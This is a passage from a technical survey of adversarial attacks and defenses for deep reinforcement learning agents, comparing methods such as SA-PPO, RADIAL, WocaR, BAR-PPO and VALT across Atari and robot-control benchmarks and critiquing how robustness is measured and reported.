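RADIAL-PPO was also tested on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels and then played levels they had never seen. In Fruitbot, an attack at 5/255 cut an ordinary PPO agent's score on the new levels from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL-PPO's score fell only from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper, RADIAL-PPO scored lower than ordinary PPO on the training levels without an attack, 6.6 compared with 8.7.

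The MAD attack, at twice the perturbation budget used in training, cut RADIAL-PPO's score from 5,252 to 3,895 on the robot task Walker2d and from 3,738 to 2,499 on Hopper. Ordinary PPO scored 670 and 970 under the same attack. A better attack could well lower these scores further.

### Blur, rotation and brightness

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, left the norm ball altogether. The experiments distorted every game frame in one of six simple ways, without using the victim's network or its behavior:

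- Brightness and contrast: each pixel s becomes αs + β.
- Compression artifacts, like those in a heavily compressed image file.
- Perspective: the frame looks slightly tilted.
- Median blur: each pixel takes the median value of its neighborhood.
- Rotation, by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 3 degrees in Pong.
- Shifting the frame by one or two pixels.

The victims were an ordinary double DQN agent, an SA-DDQN agent and a RADIAL agent. The table gives the impact on each, averaged over ten runs, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total collapse).

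| Game | Change | Vanilla | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| BankHeist | Compression artifacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| BankHeist | Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| BankHeist | Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Brightness and contrast | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
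| Pong | Compression artifacts | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Perspective | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Blur | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Pong | Rotation | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Robust training did not protect these agents against most of the changes. But the table gives almost no evidence about which agent is more robust, because nearly every entry is close to 1. Korkmaz reused perturbation strengths at which vanilla agents had already collapsed in an earlier test. The vanilla agent did best in four of the 12 rows, by at most 0.038, or 1.6 points in Pong.

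Blur is the only perturbation that separates the agents, and the robust ones handle it better. On BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost almost nothing to blur, while the vanilla agent lost nearly everything. But RADIAL lost as much as the vanilla agent, although it and SA-DDQN were designed for the same kind of ℓ∞ perturbation. The set of perturbations an agent was trained for therefore doesn't by itself predict how it will handle others.

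These distortions are far larger than one brightness step per pixel. In Pong, Korkmaz used α = 1.7 and β = 40, which raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 210.

#### Does robust training make agents more fragile?

Korkmaz concludes from a second experiment that vanilla agents are more robust than adversarially trained ones. The experiment varied the strength of compression artifacts, rotation, and changes in brightness and contrast. The adversarially trained agents lost more performance across a wide range of strengths. A brightness offset β between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected the vanilla one.

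This is a much better test than the table because it includes strengths at which the agents differ, and its results can be compared with the PGD results. Adding β to every pixel is an ℓ∞ perturbation of size β, and the values in the paper suggest that β is in 8-bit brightness steps. An offset of 3.1 is therefore about three times the training budget, and all offsets up to 5 lie inside the 5/255 set that Oikarinen and colleagues searched with PGD. SA-DQN kept 91% of its return on BankHeist under that PGD attack.

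If an offset of 4 makes the same agent collapse in the same game, PGD missed one of the simplest perturbations in the set, either because the agent's gradients are masked or because PGD's objective is poor. The two papers tested separately trained agents, so their results don't show whether this happens. A tester could find out with little compute by adding a constant offset of 1 to 5 steps to every frame and running PGD on the same agent at the same budgets.

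#### The frequency-band explanation

Korkmaz explains the fragility with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The energy at frequency f is

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all u, v with max(u, v) = f,

where F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with u waves in one direction and v in the other.

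In the game Riverraid, perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack added high-frequency energy. Compression artifacts removed high-frequency energy, while brightness and perspective changes removed low-frequency energy. Korkmaz argues that adversarial training prepares an agent only for high-frequency perturbations and makes it more vulnerable to those at other frequencies.

The account is plausible but has gaps. The set of perturbations SA-DQN was trained for includes low frequencies as well as high ones. For example, it includes raising every pixel by one step, which is a change at frequency zero. The training leaves out large changes of any frequency.

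The bands also don't match the damage very well. Blur and compression artifacts both remove fine detail, yet one had an impact of 0.003 on SA-DDQN in BankHeist and the other 0.960. The effect of a brightness change depends on its settings. Korkmaz used β = −275 in Riverraid but +40 in Pong and BankHeist, where the formula αs + β raises the energy in every band unless bright pixels saturate. A fair test of the explanation would use perturbations with the same maximum pixel change but different frequencies.

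### Later tests of the same changes

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated four of these attacks with a milder rotation of one degree and a shift of one pixel. They included DMBP, a defense that reconstructs the true frame with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) before the agent acts. The table gives the returns. Without an attack, the DQN agent scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

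| Game | Change | DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Pong | Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Pong | Rotation | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Pong | Shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |
| Freeway | Brightness and contrast | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Freeway | Blur | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Freeway | Rotation | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Freeway | Shift | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN beat the vanilla agent in five of the eight rows, tied in one and lost in two. These results contradict a general rule that robust training makes agents more fragile, but they don't refute Korkmaz's curves, which covered many perturbation strengths. The evidence is also weak, because all the SA-DQN scores have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that repeated runs may have replayed the same game.

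DMBP did well with a diffusion model trained only on clean frames. After Sun and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to its training, it scored 20 in Pong under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of (2, 1), the strengths Korkmaz used. An agent can therefore withstand these changes if its designers know to prepare for them.

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) looked for the directions in which agents are most sensitive. At each visited state, the method computes the gradient that most quickly makes the preferred action less likely. It then finds the single direction that best fits all these gradients. Robustly trained agents had different sensitive directions from vanilla agents, and their sensitivity fluctuated much more over time.

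This shows that robust training changes an agent's weaknesses without removing them, but it doesn't show that the new weaknesses reduce reward more than the old ones. The method also relies on the victim's gradients, which may be masked. The 2024 paper describes the earlier result as showing that robust training limits generalization, which is a narrower claim than saying that vanilla agents are more robust.

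### Perturbations that change slowly

A standard attacker can push a sensor reading up at one step and down at the next. Real disturbances, such as wind, usually change more gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limited how fast a perturbation can change. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy both

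‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

In the experiments, ε̄, the limit on how much the perturbation can change per step, is usually ε/5. With ε = 0.075, an attacker under this limit needs ten steps to move a sensor error from +0.075 to −0.075, while an ordinary attacker needs one.

Coupling shrinks the attacker's set, since for a given ε every coupled attack is also an ordinary attack. Damage from a coupled attack within the training budget therefore counts against the original robustness claim, unlike damage from blur or rotation. Liang and colleagues call their definition a generalization because it includes the ordinary attack as a special case. Two perturbations of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the limit ε̄ on that difference has no effect once it reaches 2ε.

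Learned coupled attackers did more harm than learned ordinary ones, although in theory the strongest coupled attacker can't do more harm than the strongest ordinary one. Against WocaR-PPO, an attacker with the limit ε̄ set to 0.02 worked well, and the agent's return rose as Liang and colleagues loosened that limit. Loosening it can't weaken the strongest possible attacker, so the attackers trained with looser limits must have missed attacks available to them.

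Liang and colleagues suggest that the smaller set is easier to search and that a steady push in one direction is harder to resist. Under the coupled attack, the WocaR robot tended to fall to one side. Korkmaz's 2022 transfer attack applies the same perturbation to every frame, which is the extreme case of coupling (ε̄ = 0).

The paper's own defense, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries. In each round, it finds the best mix of each group, then trains a new agent against the mix of adversaries and a new adversary against the mix of agents. The table gives returns under a variant of the attack that ties each perturbation to the average of the last ten.

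| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

Earlier papers reported PA-AD scores without coupling for seven of these combinations of robot and defense. The coupled score is lower in all seven, by 41 to 323 points. The earlier attacks may not have been the strongest possible, but the agents came from different training runs, which could explain gaps of this size.

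GRAD leads the better of the other two defenses by between 5% (on HalfCheetah) and 36% (on Humanoid). Liang and colleagues report that, under the original form of coupling, GRAD leads the strongest baseline by an average of 45%. GRAD trained against coupled attackers and for longer than the ATLA agents (10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million), so the lead doesn't come from the game-theoretic method alone.

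Coupling made no clear difference in the one pixel-based comparison by Sun and colleagues. At 15/255 on Freeway, an agent with a diffusion-based defense scored 29.0 under PA-AD and 28.5 under the coupled version of PA-AD.

### Is the norm ball the right set?

One side of the dispute holds that a defense should be judged only against the threats it claims to cover. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested SA-DQN at 1/255, so rotated frames don't test their claim. Oikarinen and colleagues were also explicit about the limit, leaving brightness and contrast changes to future work and warning that words like "robustness" can mislead people outside the field.

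Korkmaz responds that researchers chose the norm ball as a stand-in for changes that people can't see, so an agent that fails under other invisible changes has failed at the purpose of its training. To support this, Korkmaz used LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of image-recognition networks, to measure how much each perturbation changes the look of the frames. In Pong, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had a distance of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for rotation and 0.01 for the perspective change.

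That comparison doesn't apply to the budget the defenses trained for. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Freeway, PGD at 1/255 had an LPIPS distance of 0.002, while a one-degree rotation had 0.035 and blur had 0.354. They also argue that people can easily see the larger rotations and shifts that Korkmaz used in Pong. Two automatic detectors missed the small rotation and shift, but they were designed to detect unusual changes between consecutive frames, and a constant distortion causes few.

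Korkmaz's attacks therefore don't contradict the narrow claim that ℓ∞ training protects agents against the perturbations it covers, but they show that it doesn't protect them against subtle changes in general. Small rotations and shifts are enough to defeat SA-DQN in Pong, though a careful observer might notice them.

Conversely, a perturbation with a small norm can change what a frame means. Sun and colleagues' SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model to generate a plausible next frame, and the gradient of the victim's Q-function to steer that frame toward one that triggers a bad action. In Freeway, for example, SHIFT can add a car that isn't there. The generated frames were closer to the true ones in ℓ2 distance than PGD's, even when PGD had a small budget.

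SHIFT reduced the scores of vanilla DQN, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN to −21 in Pong. In Freeway, the vanilla agent scored 1.2 while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored about 20, but Sun and colleagues used stronger guidance against the vanilla agent, so the gap may not come from the defenses. In BankHeist, where the guidance was equal, the three agents scored 0, 3 and 6 respectively.

Failure against SHIFT is hard to count as a flaw in a defense. An agent that sees a car should wait for it to pass, and an agent trained to ignore false cars would also ignore real ones. Withstanding SHIFT requires some way to tell that the observation is false, such as memory or a second sensor.

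*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) allows only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, so the set of perturbations depends on the task. With this restriction, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy under attack, which removes the conflict that Zhang and colleagues found in SA-MDPs.

But restricting the set to perturbations that leave the best action unchanged also excludes some of the most dangerous attacks. The false GPS reading that sends a car into a wall works because the best action at 10.2 meters differs from the best action at 9.5. Designers also can't compute the set without knowing the best action in every state. Li and colleagues still use the usual values of ε in their robot experiments.

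In those experiments, training against the strongest adversary lowered the unattacked return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. The robust Ant agent kept 96% of its return under the worst of six attacks, but that was only 1,648 points, while the ordinary agent earned 5,381 without an attack. An operator who mainly expects perturbations outside the norm ball would give up two thirds of the return on Ant for protection that may not apply.

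## Comparisons of many defenses under many attacks

A designer choosing between defenses needs scores from the same tasks, attacks and budgets. Researchers usually present these in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each attack. Each entry is an average return and, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on W, the lowest return that any attacker can force on that agent.

### Minimum and average scores

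An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the score to read is the lowest in the row. It is also the tightest of the row's upper bounds. Adding a weak attack to the table can't raise the minimum, but it can raise the average. Suppose two agents have these returns:

| Agent | Noise | MAD | SA-RL | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,100 | 400 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,500 |

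A's average return is 300 points higher than B's, but under the SA-RL attack, A gets about a quarter of B's return. If the tester adds a second kind of noise that gives the same results as the first, A's lead in average return grows to 475 points, while the minimum returns stay the same.

The same reversal occurs in published results. On Ant, Li and colleagues ran six attacks on SA-PPO and on their own defense, BAR-PPO. SA-PPO has the higher average return, 4,387 against 4,160, but its lowest return is 2,355, compared with 2,825 for BAR-PPO. Ranking defenses by a single strong attack is also unreliable. On Hopper, the best of the four defenses they tested is SA-PPO under RS, BAR-PPO under SA-RL, and WocaR under PA-AD.

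Even the minimum can be far above W. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a version of SA-PPO with memory, which earned 4,323 on Walker2d without an attack. It still earned at least 3,967 under noise, three gradient attacks, and SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries trained with PPO. When the same two kinds of adversary were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm, the return fell to 293 under SA-RL and 281 under PA-AD.

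SA-RL did as well as PA-AD, which uses the victim's gradients while SA-RL doesn't, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the earlier high scores. Those scores were higher because of how the adversaries learned. SAC isn't always the better choice for training them, though. On Hopper, the same kind of agent scored 3,686 against an SA-RL adversary trained with SAC and 1,528 against one trained with PPO.

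### What 50 episodes can show

In the ATLA study, Zhang and colleagues report that SA-PPO's average return on Hopper under the learned attack was 1,076 ± 791 over 50 episodes. The 791 is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual episodes differ. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is 791/√50 ≈ 112, giving a 95% interval of about 850 to 1,300.

The next table compares SA-PPO with the other Hopper agents in the study, each under its strongest attack. Readers should rely on a difference between agents only if it is at least twice its standard error.

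| Agent | Lowest return | Gap to SA-PPO | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 ± 9 | −440 | 112 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 ± 40 | −100 | 112 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 ± 191 | +148 | 115 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 1,772 ± 802 | +696 | 159 |

Fifty episodes are enough to rank SA-PPO above ordinary PPO and below the full version of ATLA, but too few to rank it against the other two ATLA agents. According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's table SA-PPO scores higher on both. Its lead on Hopper could be due to chance, while its lead on Walker2d is 695 points, more than three standard errors.

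An average return of 1,076 may also describe a typical episode poorly. For example, 46 episodes with a return of about 850 and four with 3,700 would give nearly the same average and standard deviation, but the attack would have succeeded in 92% of episodes. The median return, or the share of episodes in which the robot fell, would help readers judge whether the average is typical.

Picking the lowest of many averages also biases the result downward, because some averages are low by luck. If 200 adversaries were equally strong and each average had a standard error of 112, the lowest would typically be about 300 points too low. Real adversaries differ widely in strength, so the bias is probably much smaller. A tester can remove it by running the chosen adversary again on new episodes.

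### Training runs and attack searches

The standard error above describes one trained agent facing one adversary. It leaves out the variation between training runs, which is why Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents. If robustness varied between runs with a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of 21 agents would typically beat the average by about 950 points, so reporting only that agent would exaggerate the defense's robustness.

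They attacked all 21 agents with noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, ranked them by their lowest return, and chose the median agent. Only that agent then faced the learned adversaries. So the SA-RL score of 1,076 comes from an agent that was typical under four weaker attacks but may not be typical under SA-RL. They did tune SA-PPO fairly, training 21 agents for each candidate weight of its penalty and keeping the weight with the most robust median agent.

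The median of 21 agents is an uncertain estimate of a method's true median. The interval between the 6th- and 16th-ranked agents contains the true median about 97% of the time. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method, so the interval from the 5th to the 13th contains it 95% of the time. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight, and even the interval from the 2nd to the 7th contains it only 93% of the time. The papers' main tables show only the median agent, so readers can't see how wide these intervals are. A developer who trains a single agent has an even chance of getting one less robust than the published median.

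An agent's return under attack also depends on when training stops. Zhang and colleagues used RS to attack checkpoints of the ATLA agent with memory and the SA penalty. On Hopper, the agent's return under attack was 3,181 after 80% of training and 2,244 at the end. On Walker2d, it fell from 1,744 at 40% to 739 at 60%, then rose to 3,239.

The attacker's settings are another source of variation. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent, varying the learning rate, its schedule and a bonus for random exploration. The learning rates ranged from 0.3 to 3 times a reference value, which was the learning rate of the adversary used in training for ATLA agents and the agent's own learning rate for the others. The search therefore did not cover the same settings for every defense.

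Nakanishi and colleagues used about 70 training runs to find the strongest PPO adversary for an agent. Whether 70 is enough depends on how rare good settings are. A tester who tried a random 70 of Sun and colleagues' 216 SA-RL settings would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding the only one that did severe damage.

### Robust PPO agents under six attacks

Li and colleagues compared SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO, WocaR-PPO and BAR-PPO under noise, the critic attack, MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. They retrained the three older defenses with the official code.

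BAR-PPO is meant to address the low returns of agents that train against the strongest adversary. Its developers argue that such training creates many policies that are robust but earn low returns, and that small updates can't escape them. In a small test problem, about a third of starting policies got stuck at one of these policies. BAR-PPO instead uses SGLD to find the perturbation that most changes the agent's action distribution, trains under that perturbation, and adds PPO's ordinary objective.

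The table gives the lowest average return over the six attacks, from 50 episodes each.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 1,286 | 993 | 1,171 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 336 | 997 | 426 | 1,064 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | −213 | 1,443 | 1,327 | 2,270 | 3,181 |
| Ant | −3,107 | 2,355 | 2,364 | 1,830 | 2,825 |

BAR-PPO ranks first on every robot, though its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper is small enough to be chance. The ranking below it varies by robot, with one defense second on Hopper and Ant and another second on the other two. Every defense beats ordinary PPO, but on Hopper even the best one loses almost two thirds of its return.

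Noise and SA-RL are black-box attacks, but the comparison includes no transfer attack. That is a pity in the case of RADIAL, whose scores hint at gradient masking. SA-RL, which doesn't use gradients, left RADIAL with a lower return than PA-AD did on all four robots. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, SA-RL was also the stronger attack on ordinary PPO, which has no defense to mask its gradients. On the other two robots, the order reversed:

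| Robot | PPO: SA-RL | PPO: PA-AD | RADIAL: SA-RL | RADIAL: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 719 | 336 | 426 | 1,353 |
| Ant | −1,398 | −3,107 | 2,364 | 3,261 |

PA-AD took only one gradient step toward each of its targets in these tests, so a weak search could also explain the result. Repeating PA-AD with more steps, or computing the perturbations on a second RADIAL agent, would help distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier tests by Liang and colleagues, PA-AD was the stronger attack on RADIAL on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so the pattern may be specific to the retrained agents.

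### Changing the learning algorithm

Nearly all robust robot controllers use PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. SAC reuses stored experience, so it needs fewer steps in the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues built a defense for SAC called VALT. VALT uses the agent's Q-function to find the false observations that would trigger the worst actions, and trains the agent on them. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's value is the negative of the agent's value under attack. Unlike ATLA, VALT therefore doesn't need an adversary that gathers its own experience. On HalfCheetah, VALT trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for ATLA.

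One version, VALT-EPS, searches for the worst observation with PGD and mixes it with random noise. The other, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce the false observations.

Each agent faced noise, MAD, RS, PGD on its own value function, and both PPO-trained and SAC-trained versions of SA-RL and PA-AD. The table gives each agent's lowest average return across these attacks, with each average taken over 20 episodes. SA-SAC is SAC with the SA penalty. The SA-PPO agents here have memory.

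| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 871 | 540 | −128 | −404 |
| SA-PPO | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| WocaR | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |
| SAC | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SA-SAC | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

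VALT-EPS ranks first on Hopper and HalfCheetah, SA-SAC on Walker2d, and SA-PPO on Ant. Some of these leads are uncertain. On Walker2d, for instance, SA-SAC leads VALT-SOFT by only half the standard error of the difference.

On Hopper, SAC without a defense kept 93% of its return and beat every robust PPO agent, so the learning algorithm mattered more there than the defense. On the other three robots, undefended SAC lost almost all of its return.

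*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides defenses into those that add a robustness term to the loss, such as SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR, and those that train under attack, such as ATLA and PA-ATLA. Neither family is consistently more robust in these results. Among the PPO agents, ATLA is the most robust on Hopper and HalfCheetah, WocaR on Walker2d and SA-PPO on Ant.

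SA-RL again provides a black-box test, though Nakanishi and colleagues note that their attackers use the victim's own scaling of the sensor readings. They ran no transfer attack and did not test RADIAL. The results for VALT-EPS on HalfCheetah show no sign of gradient masking. Its lowest return, 4,647, came from a white-box attack, PGD on its own Q-function, which closely resembles its training. Under SA-RL, its return was at least 5,216.

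Of these robot comparisons, only the ATLA study includes a transfer attack, Snooping, which computes perturbations on an imitator. Snooping did not give the lowest score for any of the study's 28 combinations of robot and agent, so leaving it out would not have changed the published minimums.

### Filters in front of the agent

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library for running such comparisons and a benchmark of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense. The agents are DQN, PPO and SAC, each trained on a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task. The defenses are filters that process each observation before the agent receives it. The benchmark doesn't include SA-PPO, RADIAL or WocaR.

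The attacks are FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential inputs. All three are white-box, and Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks, adversarial training and certified defenses to future work.

Their score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the undefended agent when it is not attacked, so a score of 1 means no loss. The next table gives the lowest score over the three attacks. The smoothing filter averages the last three observations, and squeezing rounds each input to one of 16 levels.

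| Task and agent | No filter | Smoothing | Median | Noise | Squeezing | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.728 | 0.429 | −0.499 | −2.027 |
| Landing, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.285 | −0.862 | −0.737 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 1.001 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.153 |

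Smoothing ranks first on the landing task, but it cuts the highway SAC agent's score by almost half, even though the attacks do no harm to that agent when it is undefended. That contradicts the abstract, which describes smoothing as consistently strong. On three of the four agents, outlier clipping and the attack detector do far more damage than the attacks.

The table omits the two PPO agents. The landing agent's baseline return was so low that its scores range from −16.7 to 1.9. The highway agent scored exactly 1.000 in every case, as an agent that ignores its observations would.

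Averaging over budgets has the same drawback as averaging over attacks. The budgets run from 0 to 0.05. An agent whose return stays at the full baseline up to 0.025 and then falls linearly to zero at 0.05 scores 0.75, the same as one that earns three quarters of the baseline at every budget.

The attacks are also weaker than they could be. PGD uses steps of ε/10, which often leave part of the budget unused. This may be why FGSM did more damage than PGD to the undefended landing DQN agent. The attacks also follow the policy's gradient without accounting for the filter. Averaging three observations shrinks a one-time perturbation to a third of its size, but one held constant for three steps passes through in full. When Zhang and colleagues designed attacks around the filters in *ARB4WM*, such filters restored little of the lost performance.

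### Authors' scores and independent scores

The following table compares the lowest returns reported in each defense's original paper with those from the two later robot studies. The SA-PPO paper predates the PA-AD attack, but all the other scores come from tests that included it.

| Defense and robot | Defense's authors | Li and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 1,076 | 1,286 | 1,528 |
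| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 2,908 | 997 | 281 |
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 1,443 | 2,839 |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 2,511 | 2,355 | 3,196 |
| WocaR, Hopper | 2,390 | 1,171 | 1,575 |
| WocaR, Walker2d | 2,722 | 1,064 | 3,791 |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 2,270 | 1,566 |

For WocaR, five of the six independent scores are lower than those originally reported, most of them by a third or more. Weaker training explains part of the gap. On HalfCheetah, the original WocaR agent earned 6,032 without an attack, while the retrained ones earned 4,723 and 4,388. On Ant, Nakanishi and colleagues found WocaR slightly worse than no defense.

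RADIAL was also hard to reproduce. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues' agent earned 2,531 without an attack, about half what the original paper reported. PA-ATLA was easier to reproduce, although Nakanishi and colleagues' scores on the four robots were 286 to 623 points below those in its original paper.

The scores for SA-PPO differ in both directions. The large drop on Walker2d comes mainly from newer attacks. Sun and colleagues reduced SA-PPO's return there to 1,042 with PA-AD, an attack they designed. This is close to the 997 that Li and colleagues found with a newly trained agent.

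On Ant, however, Sun and colleagues reduced SA-PPO's return to −1,296, while Li and colleagues' lowest score was 2,355. This gap probably reflects a difference between the SA-PPO agents rather than a weak attack, since Li and colleagues' PA-AD attack reduced ordinary PPO to −3,107. Their SA-PPO agent earned 5,367 without an attack, about 1,100 more than the original.

Two groups wrote most of the attacks and defenses in these tables. Zhang, Chen and their coauthors developed the defenses SA-PPO and ATLA and the attacks MAD, RS and SA-RL. Sun, Zheng, Liang and Huang wrote the papers on the PA-AD attack and the PA-ATLA and WocaR defenses. Each group has exposed serious weaknesses in its own earlier work or the other's. But a group that tests a defense against its own attack while designing it can easily tune the defense to that attack. The SAC-trained adversaries of Nakanishi and colleagues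 are a useful check because they came from outside both groups. They reduced SA-PPO's return on Walker2d to less than a tenth of its return under the usual PPO-trained adversaries.
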